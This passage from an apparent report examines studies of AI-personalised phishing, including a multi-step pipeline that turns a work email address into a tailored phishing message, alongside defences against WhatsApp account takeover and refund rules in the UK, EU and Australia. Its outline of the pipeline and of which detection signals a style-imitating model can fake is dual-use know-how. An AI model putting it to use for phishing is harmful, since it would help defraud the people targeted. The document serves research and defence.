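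Barracuda's attack with Copilot, whether real or staged, shows how a hijacker could use such a tool, but not how close the imitation was. How much a hijacker gains depends partly on where the assistant runs. Copilot comes with the work account, so an intruder may get the mailbox and the writing tool with the same login. The ChatGPT add-on runs on the owner's Mac, so an attacker who has only linked a browser to the owner's WhatsApp account could not use it. That attacker would have to copy the chats into another chatbot, which takes a little more work and has the weaknesses of prompting with samples.

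## Field trials of AI-written personalised phishing

Field trials come closer to real fraud than studies of writing style, because researchers send harmless phishing messages to real inboxes and count who clicks. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues targeted 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The click rate was 3.9% for generic messages, 10.0% for messages personalised by an AI and 24.2% for messages personalised by a person.

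### From an email address to a tailored message

The researchers collected work addresses from staff directories and department websites, as an attacker would, and guessed others from common names. They found public information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741 addresses. A chain of language models then turned this information into emails:

1. A program searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five pages in the results.
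2. One model extracted what each page contained about the address's owner, such as a name, a field of work or an institution.
3. A second model combined the extracts into a profile.
4. A third chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders, for example someone from a conference or a training programme.
5. A fourth picked a topic and wrote the email.

A microscopist, for example, might have received an invitation to an imaging seminar from someone she had never heard of. The trial therefore tested messages that were tailored to the recipient but did not imitate anyone the recipient knew.

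The researchers ran all the models that handled personal data on their own hardware. In a small test with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models, so a stronger model might well have led to more clicks.

### Who received which message

| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people: a password reset for the university's file-sharing service | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
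| Generic, written by AI: a survey about communication at the university | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

A senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote the 100 emails in the last row. The researcher had five minutes to read about each recipient and two minutes to write, and used the same invented senders as the AI. Only 99 emails were delivered, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's result.

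The trial was part of the university's regular phishing training. The data protection officers of both institutions approved it, and the university's security officer and administration reviewed the design. The staff council had approved the training, which was mandatory, so the researchers did not ask for individual consent. A week before the first phishing email, they told everyone that an exercise was coming, without giving dates. They read every personalised email in advance and removed four. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise, and all the recipients were told in a final message that it was over.

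The researchers counted clicks anonymously so that the university could not punish anyone. Because the researchers did not know whose click was whose, nobody could withdraw afterwards. Unlike the Indiana University team in 2005, they did not use the names of the recipients' real friends.

The advance warning probably lowered all the click rates, but the university had set its spam filter to let the messages through. The exemption may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

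### Where the ratio of 2.74 comes from

Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74, but they don't show the calculation. The figure matches a comparison of all personalised emails, including those a person wrote, with all generic ones. The personalised emails got 354 clicks from 3,276 delivered (10.8%), and the generic ones got 144 from 3,653 (3.9%). For the AI-written emails alone, the ratio is about 2.5. The published 10.0% click rate for personalised AI emails is based on emails sent, while the other rows of the table use emails delivered; using emails delivered here too raises the ratio to 2.6.

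Even a ratio of 2.5 is probably too high, because most of the people who got a generic email had no public information online, and such people clicked on generic emails less often than people with public information did. A fairer comparison uses only people with public information, whom the researchers had assigned to the different emails at random. Among them, 32 of the 547 people sent a generic email clicked on it (5.9%), compared with 330 of the 3,177 sent one the AI had personalised (10.4%). The ratio is 1.8, but because so few people clicked on the generic emails, the true value could lie between about 1.25 and 2.5.

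This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the personal details, because the personalised emails also made different offers, such as an invitation instead of a password reset. Some people may simply have found the invitation more attractive. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to send some recipients the same invitation without the personal details.

### Why people with long profiles clicked less

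Among recipients of AI-personalised emails, the click rate was 12.7% for those with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium-length profiles and 6.3% for those with long profiles.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how the model used the facts. It repeated them when it had only a few, so the email stayed close to something the recipient would recognise. With a long profile, it paraphrased more and drifted towards other subjects. For example, a model given only the fact that someone looks after the library's map collection will probably mention maps, but if it has 20 facts about her, it may write about her "valuable interdisciplinary contributions" instead.

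Emails written from long profiles reused slightly less of the profile. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for short and medium profiles. The share of emails that used almost none of the profile's main words was 70% for long profiles and 62% to 65% for the other two groups. These small differences can hardly explain why the long-profile emails had a click rate half as high.

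The recipients may also have differed between groups. People with long profiles probably include well-known researchers, who get many invitations from strangers and ignore most of them. They clicked on generic emails almost as often as the others (5.5% against 6.0%), so they were not much more cautious in general. AI personalisation barely raised their click rate, but roughly doubled it in the other two groups. Profile length is also an imperfect measure of how much public information there is about someone, because a model can pad what it writes.

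A private chat history contains far more text than five web pages. If the researchers' explanation is right, an attacker who gave a model the whole history might get a vaguer message than one who gave it only a single open question between the two friends.

### What three cents covers

The published cost of less than $0.03 per email comes from dividing about $120 by 4,010 emails. The researchers spent $20 of that on web searches and estimated the other $100 for renting a graphics processor for about 50 hours. The paper's introduction gives a different figure of $150 for 3,310 emails, or about $0.045 each. Neither figure includes the work of building the system, the internet domains of the invented senders or the server that sent the emails.

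The AI took about 45 seconds per email, and the human expert took seven minutes. At the trial's click rates, each click cost about 30 cents with the AI and took the expert about half an hour of work. A criminal with thousands of targets would therefore use the AI, but one with a single valuable target would still do better to write the email by hand.

### AI against human experts

In a smaller trial, AI did as well as people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), recruited 101 volunteers, mainly through university campuses and mailing lists. The volunteers gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

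- Reworded spam had a click rate of 12%.
- An email by human experts, about a research project open to people from many fields, reached 54%.
- Emails that an AI wrote for each person, using what it had found online, also reached 54%.
- AI emails that the researchers could correct before sending reached 56%.

The tie between the AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked, compared with about five of the 13 who received the others (38%). Without the error, the AI emails might have had a higher click rate than the expert emails.

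The experts in Heiding and colleagues' study wrote one message for everyone, whereas the Braunschweig expert wrote a new email for each person. This may be one reason why the human writer clearly beat the AI in Braunschweig but not in Heiding's study. Another may be that Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger commercial model.

In both AI groups, about 40% of people said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The spam group's email differed from the others in topic and quality as well as in personalisation, so the rise from 12% to 54% does not measure the effect of personal details alone.

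Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Their trial ended when recipients clicked, so they had to assume what share of clicks would lead to a payment. They used rates from legitimate online businesses, ranging from 0.6% to 7.9%, but nobody knows whether those rates apply to fraud victims.

### A generic message from the boss

Of these trials, the one in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* comes closest to a scam from a hijacked account. It targeted 9,129 people who worked at a large public university, with emails that seemed to come from inside the university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote a version of three messages from the same instructions. The researchers then slightly edited the human versions to match GPT-4's in sender, subject and urgency.

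| Apparent sender and subject | Clicked, human text | Clicked, AI text | Entered data, human text | Entered data, AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own supervisor, about professional development | 21.67% | 21.34% | 10.64% | 11.07% |
| A university office, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.66% | 10.34% | 2.51% | 4.19% |
| An unknown colleague, about a job offer | 4.47% | 4.84% | 1.18% | 0.93% |

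The scenario affected click rates much more than the writer did. People clicked on the supervisor's message between four and five times as often as on the unknown colleague's. The messages also differed in subject, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the supervisor's name.

The researchers sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. They agreed most strongly that the internal address had made them trust the email, with an average of 4.77 out of 5. Urgency scored only 3.43. Some respondents had talked about professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, so the stock message reached them at the right moment by chance. An intruder who could read the supervisor's mailbox could time the message deliberately.

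### Naming a coworker without posing as one

Personal details can also make a message less believable if they are wrong. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) examined this with 180 working adults in the United States. Participants gave details about their jobs, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote each of them up to eight phishing emails, using four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

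When messages gave only the workplace's name, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. Adding their name and job title brought this to 36.4%, and adding their duties left it at 36.3%. The highest level, which included the coworker and the project, reached 43.0% and was the only one clearly different from the lowest. Average ratings rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100.

None of the 1,436 valid messages posed as the coworker. Usually another named person mentioned the coworker in passing, as someone might write "Taylor said you could help with this". Francia and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have discouraged direct impersonation, or that the model did not attempt it because it was not instructed to.

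In the 300 messages where a named person mentioned the coworker, participants chose the link 47.3% of the time. For the other 58 messages at the same level of detail, the rate was about 21%, as calculated from the published percentages. The model chose the senders, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap suggests that how a message uses a familiar name may matter as much as whether the name appears.

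Participants often commented on style. One found a message convincing because "it was casual, which is typical of our office", while others objected to flattery or stock phrases. No message claimed to be from someone whose writing they knew, so they were comparing the emails with the usual tone of their workplace.

A study based on Instagram posts is further removed from real behaviour. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, asked 70 people to rate screenshots of emails addressed to others. On a scale from 1 to 5, average suspicion was 2.75 for the AI's emails and 4.44 for real phishing emails. The raters who saw the AI's emails gave harmless emails an average of 3.11, so they found the AI's phishing slightly less suspicious than ordinary correspondence. They could not tell whether the personal details were true. The models also copied the intended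 victim's writing style, whereas a message sent from a friend's account would need to match the friend's.

### Why the click rates cannot be ranked

| Study | Who took part, and what they expected | Apparent sender | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | University staff, warned of a phishing exercise | Invented strangers | Clicks |
| Heiding and colleagues | Paid volunteers expecting marketing emails | Unfamiliar senders | Clicks |
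| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | University staff used to monthly exercises | A supervisor, an office or an unknown colleague | Clicks and data entered |
| Francia and colleagues | Paid participants who knew the emails were simulated phishing | Departments and named people, never the coworker | Stated intentions |

A generic AI email from a supervisor got 21% and a personalised one from a stranger got 10%. The different senders explain this gap better than the text does, so it doesn't show that personalisation makes phishing less effective. The 54% in Heiding's trial likewise doesn't show that its AI was five times as persuasive as the one in Braunschweig. Heiding's volunteers had just described their research to a university team, so they had good reason to open an email about research.

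Click rates for generic messages can vary just as much with the setting. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial with 36,699 people in which AI-written emails without personal details had click rates above 30%, especially in smaller companies. Their own generic AI email had a click rate of 3.7%.

Comparing two messages within one trial avoids most of these problems, but the ratio still depends on how good the weaker message is. The AI's emails did 4.7 times as well as reworded spam in one trial and 1.8 times as well as plausible generic emails in the other, but neither ratio measures the effect of imitating a sender.

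### Two predictions about imitation

One prediction is that imitating the sender's style would add little, because the recipient already trusts the account. The supervisor emails support this. Two writers produced different texts, neither in the supervisor's own style, and the click rates were almost identical. With about 1,500 recipients for each version, a true difference of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. The eclipse emails, which came from an office rather than a person, show that wording can matter when the sender is less familiar. But wording also made no clear difference to the job offer from an unknown colleague, so the pattern is not entirely consistent. Real attackers have also succeeded with generic text from hijacked work accounts, and in Indiana a friend's forged name was enough to get most students' passwords.

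All of this evidence concerns a single message with a link. The opposite prediction is that imitation would add a great deal once the recipient replies or the request is large. Each further message gives the recipient another chance to notice something odd. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a clumsy message from a friend's account has a 95% chance of passing without suspicion, and a good imitation has a 99% chance. If every message carries the same risk, the chance that a whole conversation passes is:

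chance for the conversation = (chance for one message)<sup>number of messages</sup>

| Messages from the scammer | Clumsy writing | Good imitation | Advantage of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 times |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 2.3 times |

Both predictions could therefore be right, one for a link sent to everybody and the other for a long conversation with one person. But the calculation assumes that suspicion comes from the writing, when it could just as easily come from the request. When participants in *Engineered Persuasion* commented on what a message asked them to do, 76% of the comments were negative. A person asked for $5,000 may phone the friend however natural the message sounds. Imitating the friend's style would therefore help with large requests only if it made people less likely to call, or more willing to accept an excuse for not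 answering.

No trial seems to have measured how often people click on messages written by a model trained on the apparent sender's own chats. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing that now includes work from 2026, lists 56 studies. None of them measures this, and no later trial that does is known.

Such a trial would send messages from each volunteer's real account. Half of the volunteer's contacts would get a stock message, and the other half would get one written by a model trained on the volunteer's chats. To reliably detect a rise in the click rate from 20% to 25%, the researchers would need about 1,100 recipients for each version, or more than 20 volunteers with 100 contacts each. To test the second prediction, they would also have to let the model answer replies and ask for money.

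The volunteers could consent to this, but their friends could not without learning about the deception in advance. Francia and colleagues chose a survey partly to avoid sending such personal, deceptive messages to real workplaces. The same objection would be stronger for a trial among friends, because the messages would exploit the recipients' own private conversations.

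## Ways to stop the messages and decide who bears the loss

Most defences check something other than a message's wording, so we can work out which ones AI imitation of a contact's writing would weaken, even without a trial. Some protect the account from takeover, some limit what an intruder can do with it, and others help the recipient decide whether to believe a message. If they all fail, the law determines who bears the loss.

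### Passkeys and two-step verification

A passkey replaces a typed password with a cryptographic key stored on the owner's device. Paganini (2026) explains in *WhatsApp Adds Stronger Security as Passkeys Hit 1 Billion* that people can use one to sign back in to WhatsApp with a fingerprint, a face scan or the phone's screen-lock code. The owner never sees the key, so even a scammer who imitates a friend well cannot talk them into reading it out. According to PPC Land's *WhatsApp drops its six-digit PIN for a full alphanumeric password*, more than one billion accounts had a passkey by August 2026. But if the service still accepts login codes sent by text message, a passkey does not help an owner who forwards one.

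Two-step verification, WhatsApp's form of two-factor authentication, covers that case. Anyone who registers the account on a new phone must enter a secret chosen by the owner as well as the six-digit code from the text message. On 25 August 2026, WhatsApp replaced the old PIN with a password that can include letters. A scammer posing as a friend who gets the code still needs the password, and it is much harder to explain why a friend would need that. Setting up two-step verification early also prevents an intruder from doing it first and locking the owner out for a week.

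A second factor apparently stopped the attackers who abused Meta's support assistant to try to reset Instagram passwords. That case does not show how many WhatsApp users would refuse to hand over both secrets.

A password or passkey does not stop an attacker from linking a device, because the owner confirms the new device from a phone that is already logged in, as Notebookcheck's *WhatsApp* explains. Both do make it harder for an intruder to keep control of an account after gaining brief access.

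A better imitation of a friend would therefore not help a scammer get past a passkey. It would help only a little against two-step verification, by making some owners more willing to give up a second secret. It would help more with linking, where the main barrier is the owner's caution about a link from a friend.

### Warnings before a device joins the account

WhatsApp has added several warnings at this stage. ThaiCERT's *Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools for WhatsApp and Messenger* (2025) describes one from October 2025 for people who start sharing their screen. A scammer who can see the screen can read a login code as it arrives.

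In March, Meta (2026) announced a warning for linking requests that seem suspicious based on "behavioral signals", which it did not list. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp protects users from a common device linking scam* describes a notice that marks the attempt as a scam and gives the device's rough location. Someone in Leeds who thinks she is voting for a friend's daughter might stop if she sees that a device in another country is trying to link to her account.

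The warning appears only when WhatsApp considers a request suspicious. According to Notebookcheck, Meta announced the warning in its Indian newsroom without naming other regions or giving a schedule. An attacker could also make the location look ordinary by routing the connection through a computer near the victim.

Gen had suggested a broader approach in December 2025. It recommended that everyone who links a device see a large, unavoidable warning that the device will get full access to their messages and media. The warning would also show the device type, the browser and whether the request came from a website. Gen also recommends limiting how many different phone numbers one source can try to link, which would make it harder to run a photo or voting page on a large scale.

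Even a warning that many people ignore could stop a chain of takeovers. In the earlier example, each hijacked WhatsApp account led to 1.5 new ones. If a warning stopped half of the people who would otherwise complete the linking, that would fall to 0.75, and the chain would shrink. The same warning would offset an imitation that doubled the number of people who opened the link. But someone who trusts the sender may also be more likely to dismiss the warning, and Meta's announcement doesn't include figures for how many people heed it.

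Owners can check for an intruder in WhatsApp's list of linked devices, which holds up to four. Notebookcheck found that the list shows when each device was last active but not when it was linked. An owner who finds an unknown browser can log it out, but cannot tell how long someone could have been reading the messages.

### Sending limits and leftover sessions

WhatsApp's limits on mass sending can hinder an attacker who has already gained access to an account. WhatsApp suspended or banned many accounts that the SORVEPOTEL malware had used to message everyone on a contact list. But Gen observed that restricting an account does not always disconnect the attacker's linked device, so the owner may get the account back while the attacker still has access.

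Gen therefore recommends that once platforms confirm an account sent spam, they automatically remove its recently linked devices. At worst, a few owners would have to relink their own laptops.

Sending limits work best against scams that rely on messaging many people. Suppose that 2% of contacts send money after a stock message. An attacker who reaches 150 contacts gets three payments on average. If WhatsApp stops the attacker after ten messages, the average falls to 0.2, or one payment for every five hijacked accounts. To get three payments from ten messages, the attacker would need a success rate of 30%, which is 15 times as high. A friend's name made only a 4.5-fold difference at Indiana University.

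Imitation alone is unlikely to achieve that. An attacker who can read the chats could get closer by choosing the ten contacts well, for example by picking people who have lent the owner money before.

### Detecting an account that behaves unusually

A simple sending limit applies equally to everyone, including people who write to 100 contacts on New Year's Eve. A system can instead compare each account's activity with its own past. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues developed an early and influential system of this kind in *COMPA* (2013), a study of hijacked accounts on Twitter and Facebook.

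The program COMPA builds a profile from an account's earlier messages, covering the time of day, the app used for posting, the language, the topics, the websites the owner links to and the people the owner addresses. On Facebook, the profile also includes whether those people belong to the same local network. COMPA scores how far a new message departs from each habit and combines the scores. If someone who always posts in English from an iPhone in the evening posts a link in Portuguese from another app at 4 a.m., the message gets a high score.

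One unusual message is weak evidence that an account has been hijacked, because people travel, buy new phones and take up new hobbies. COMPA therefore looks for groups of accounts that post similar text or links at about the same time. It flags a group only if a large share of the messages differ from their owners' usual behavior. Egele and colleagues tested it on more than 1.4 billion Twitter messages and 106 million Facebook messages. They later adapted it to news agencies and companies, which post more regularly than most individuals, so a single message can stand out.

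Scammers could make the grouping less effective by using a language model to reword the request for each contact, so that the texts no longer look alike. The texts might still share a link or a bank account number. WhatsApp already can't compare texts on its servers unless a recipient reports them, because messages are end-to-end encrypted. It can still see which devices are connected and how quickly they send messages.

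Newer systems look for unusual behaviour at other points. WhatsApp's linking warning does so before a takeover. Facebook is testing alerts for friend requests from accounts with signs such as few mutual friends or a profile in a different country, which could expose a copied profile. In workplaces, Ho and colleagues' detector measures how unusual an email's group of recipients is. Banks look for unusual payments, and two rejected the transfer for the birthday photographer before a third let it through.

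### Why writing style is the easiest signal to fake

A style-based detector is trained on the owner's old messages. A hijacker who can read the chats can use the same messages to train an imitation, or to test several drafts and send the one that looks most typical. The other signals depend on what the attacker does, and changing them takes more time or equipment, or leaves the attacker with fewer victims. The table shows what an attacker would have to change, inferred from how each check works.

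| What the detector checks | What the hijacker must do to look normal | How much a model trained on the chats helps |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Write as the owner writes | A great deal |
| Time of sending | Wait for the owner's usual hours | Hardly, since the old messages already show the times |
| Device and network | Work from the owner's device or fake its details | Not at all |
| Links | Send none, or use a site the owner often links to | Very little |
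| Number of recipients | Write to only a few people | Indirectly, if each message earns more |
| Request for money | Delay it or ask for something else | Somewhat, by fitting it into the conversation |

Style checks also raised too many false alarms in email, and a short chat message gives them even less to work with.

The other checks also miss some attacks. SORVEPOTEL sends messages from the victim's own computer, so a check for unknown devices misses it, but the speed of the messages and the number of recipients reveal it. A patient attacker who uses a linked browser may send messages that look normal, but the device check can detect the new browser.

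### Calling the friend

The NCSC advises people who doubt a message to contact the sender another way. An ordinary phone call to a number they already have is usually best. If the scammer has registered the account on another phone, a WhatsApp call may ring on that phone, and the scammer could answer in a cloned voice. An ordinary call reaches the account owner's phone unless the scammer has also taken over the phone number.

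Voice cloning therefore helps a scammer most when the scammer calls the victim or sends a recording, because the victim has not chosen the number. A familiar voice on an incoming call is weak evidence of who is calling, so the recipient should hang up and call back on a number they already have.

Many people in the earlier cases discovered the scam by calling the account's owner, but often after they had paid. Those cases cannot show how well calling before paying works, because someone who calls first and keeps their money may never report anything. A call can fail, as it did in the Jamaican case, where the scammer ignored it and claimed to be in a Zoom meeting. A good imitation could make such an excuse more believable, or keep the recipient from calling at all. Waiting to pay until the friend answers protects against both the excuse and the imitation.

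A family password works even against a perfect imitation of voice and style, because the impostor would also have to know a secret. The family should agree on it in person, since a password agreed in a chat becomes part of the chat history. The person with doubts should ask for the password and never type it first. The family needs a new one after anyone has used it in a chat that may be compromised. Few people will arrange passwords with all their friends, but they can instead ask a friend about something that neither of them has put in writing.

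The NCSC recommends that account owners who learn of a takeover immediately warn all their contacts by text message, phone or email. A warning from the hijacked account would be less useful because the attacker could contradict it in the same chat.

### Phone warnings that leave out friends

Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026) describes Scam Alert, an optional test feature announced in August. It uses a machine-learning model downloaded to the phone to flag likely scams, but it checks only messages from people who are not in the user's contacts.

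Messenger's scam detection has a similar gap. It warns users about suspicious messages from a new contact and offers an AI review of the recent chat. Meta said in March 2026 it was extending the feature to more countries.

Both features could help someone who gets a "Hi Mum" text from an unknown number. Neither would check a loan request from a saved friend's hijacked account, whether or not the message imitated the friend well. There is a practical reason to leave friends out. They often ask each other for money, send links and write in a hurry, so people would soon ignore a warning that appeared every time.

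If Meta extended Scam Alert to saved contacts, checking what a message asks for would work better than checking its style. A model could look for requests to send money to a new bank account, share a login code or link a device. A scammer imitating the contact might delay the request or surround it with friendly conversation, but would have to make it eventually.

### Who pays for an £800 transfer

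Suppose a criminal hijacks someone's WhatsApp account and uses it to ask a friend for a loan, and the friend sends £800 to a bank account the criminal controls. The law treats this as an authorised payment because the friend told the bank to make it, even though they were deceived.

The UK, the EU and Australia would handle the loss very differently:

| | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since October 2024 | Final vote due on 14 December | Law passed, most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
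| What the victim gets back | Usually £700 to £800 | Nothing under the new impersonation rule | Depends on whether a company failed in its duties |
| Who pays the refund | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Nobody | The company or companies at fault |
| What the messaging service must do | Nothing under this scheme | Warn users and act against impersonation fraud | Take reasonable steps against scams |

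### The UK's mandatory refunds

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes the British refund rules. Payment firms normally have to refund a victim of authorised payment fraud within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank may withhold up to £100, so the person in the example would receive between £700 and £800. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

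To qualify for reimbursement, the money must have gone from one UK account to another through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the country's main systems for immediate and same-day transfers. Transfers abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange do not qualify. The bank can also refuse to reimburse a customer who did not take enough care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning or waiting too long to report the scam. It cannot refuse on this ground if a vulnerability made it materially harder for the customer to avoid the scam. A good imitation of the contact would probably strengthen the victim's case, because it makes believing the message more reasonable.

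Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of authorised payment scams over Faster Payments was on average 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. There was no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. The firms that started with the most fraud had the largest reductions. Frontier Economics reasonably takes this as a sign that the policy worked, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

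Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all the money people lost to such scams, including payments that the rule does not cover. For claims it does cover, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* gives a rate of 97%. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that victims have got back 88% of lost money, or £316 million, since the policy began. The person in the example therefore has a very good chance of a refund, but a refund is not guaranteed. The share of all losses refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms record cases differently.

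The main objection to the rule is that banks pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. WhatsApp would owe nothing for the £800, even if the attacker had used its linking feature and stayed connected after the owner's friends reported the messages. Some people Frontier Economics consulted argued that the rule may miss the companies best placed to prevent scams. But banks can still stop the payment. Before the rule, a bank that received stolen money generally had no duty to refund the victim, so it had less reason to look for mule accounts. This justifies making banks pay, but it does not explain why platforms should pay nothing.

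Critics also worry that people will be careless if they expect a refund. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator found no evidence of significant carelessness of this kind. In a survey by the regulator, described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, victims who had received a refund felt more vigilant afterwards. They may not have acted more carefully, though, and people who have just lost money may not be typical. A stronger reason to doubt the objection is that only 24% of consumers know about the policy, according to Frontier Economics. Most people therefore cannot be relying on it, though that could change.

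The policy's net financial gain is well below the £73 million fall in fraud, because payment firms face extra costs. Frontier Economics estimates these costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Including scams that victims have not yet noticed could add £18 million to the benefits. But fraud using international payments has grown by £39 million a year. If the policy caused all of that growth, the result would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million, even with the additional £18 million. Frontier Economics still expects a gain, because fraud would probably have grown without the policy.

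### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The EU's new rules are close to adoption. The member states' governments approved the text by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), and a committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) says that the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its extended name check after 27 months. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* gives a range of 18 to 21 months from publication. Either way, the main rules are unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028.

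Article 59 of the agreed text (European Parliament, 2026) requires a bank to refund a consumer who was deceived by someone posing as that bank through channels that appear to be the bank's. It would not entitle the person in the example to a refund, because the fraudster posed as a friend. This gap affects a growing number of people in Portugal, where police warned in November that WhatsApp takeovers used to ask relatives for money had nearly tripled since September, according to The Portugal Brief.

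Other parts of the regulation might prevent the payment. Banks must check whether the name the customer enters matches the receiving account, and must refund the money if they fail to do this properly and that causes a faulty payment. A scammer can get around the check by giving the mule's real name with an excuse, as the sellers of the Oasis tickets did when they said the account belonged to a friend. Customers can also set their own spending limits, and an increase normally takes effect only after four hours. A victim with a limit of €500 would have time to call the friend before sending the equivalent of £800.

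Article 59a requires communication services to detect and prevent impersonation fraud. EU telecoms law counts messaging apps as communication services, so WhatsApp would probably have to act against hijacked accounts. The article does not give victims a right to a refund if WhatsApp fails to do so.

Platforms may still have to pay in other cases. European Parliament's *Payment services deal* quotes René Repasi, Parliament's lead negotiator on the regulation, as saying that platforms where fraud started must sometimes reimburse banks. Mondaq's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package* says platforms are liable if they fail to remove fraudulent content. This rule fits a fake investment advertisement that a bank has reported and the platform has left online. It fits a private message less well, because the bank would normally learn of the message only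 after the payment. If the bank does not have to refund the £800, it also has nothing to recover from WhatsApp.

The technology industry objects even to this limited liability. In Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*, the trade association CCIA Europe says the deal favours big banks and telecoms companies and makes things easier for fraudsters. Repasi replies that platforms should share the cost of fraud that begins with them, and that banks also have to pay more when they fail to do their part.

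For the person in the example, the more important objection is that the refund right is too narrow. In the UK, fraud fell after banks became responsible for refunds, even though they do not control WhatsApp. This weakens a possible defence of the rule, that a bank can protect its own phone number and name but has no control over a friend's WhatsApp account.

Under the narrow rule, whether a victim gets a refund can also depend on who made the payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief then transferred about €700. On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that her bank had to refund the money immediately, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent, though it could try to recover the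 loss from her later. If the thief had persuaded her to send the €700 herself, this rule would not have entitled her to a refund.

The new regulation will reduce that protection. Under Article 56, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence can withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, and can then refuse to pay if it confirms the negligence.

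### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's scam law covers the whole chain of companies involved in a scam, starting with banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), the instrument that names the first businesses took effect on 23 May 2026. The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026) includes instant messaging services as a category, so it probably covers WhatsApp.

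*Scams Prevention Framework*, published by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, gives 31 March 2027 as the start date for most duties and the end of 2027 for others. The national audit office, the ANAO, counted 15 major delays in the preparations as of March 2026, so the timetable may slip.

Corrs' *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* explains that companies will have to take reasonable steps against scams. According to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, a refund depends on whether a company lacked the required controls. The victim in the example would first complain to the companies involved, then to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free service that will handle disputes with all three sectors. The victim could argue that the bank ignored signs of a mule account, or that WhatsApp left the attacker connected after the friend reported the takeover. If every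 company had taken reasonable steps, the victim would bear the whole loss.

A good imitation could therefore hurt an Australian victim's case, although it could help a British victim show that believing the message was reasonable. An Australian company could argue that no reasonable precaution would have caught the message. That argument would be weak if the company had missed an unknown device or a suspicious receiving account, since neither sign depends on the message's wording.

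The Consumer Action Law Centre, an Australian consumer group, calls the complaints process "unworkable" and warns that victims may have to work through complex procedures alone (quoted in NICE Actimize's *2026 Status of the Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, 2026). Someone who has lost £800 would need evidence of what WhatsApp or the bank knew. That evidence is in the companies' own records, and getting it may take more effort than the refund is worth.

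Supporters can reply that with a single complaints authority, victims don't have to work out which company to pursue in which forum, and that this is the only one of the three systems in which the messaging service might have to compensate the victim directly. That argument holds only if the authority obtains the companies' records itself. Regulators can also act without waiting for individual victims. ASIC has already secured a A$35 million penalty against a bank for failings in scam prevention, before the framework's duties begin, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.
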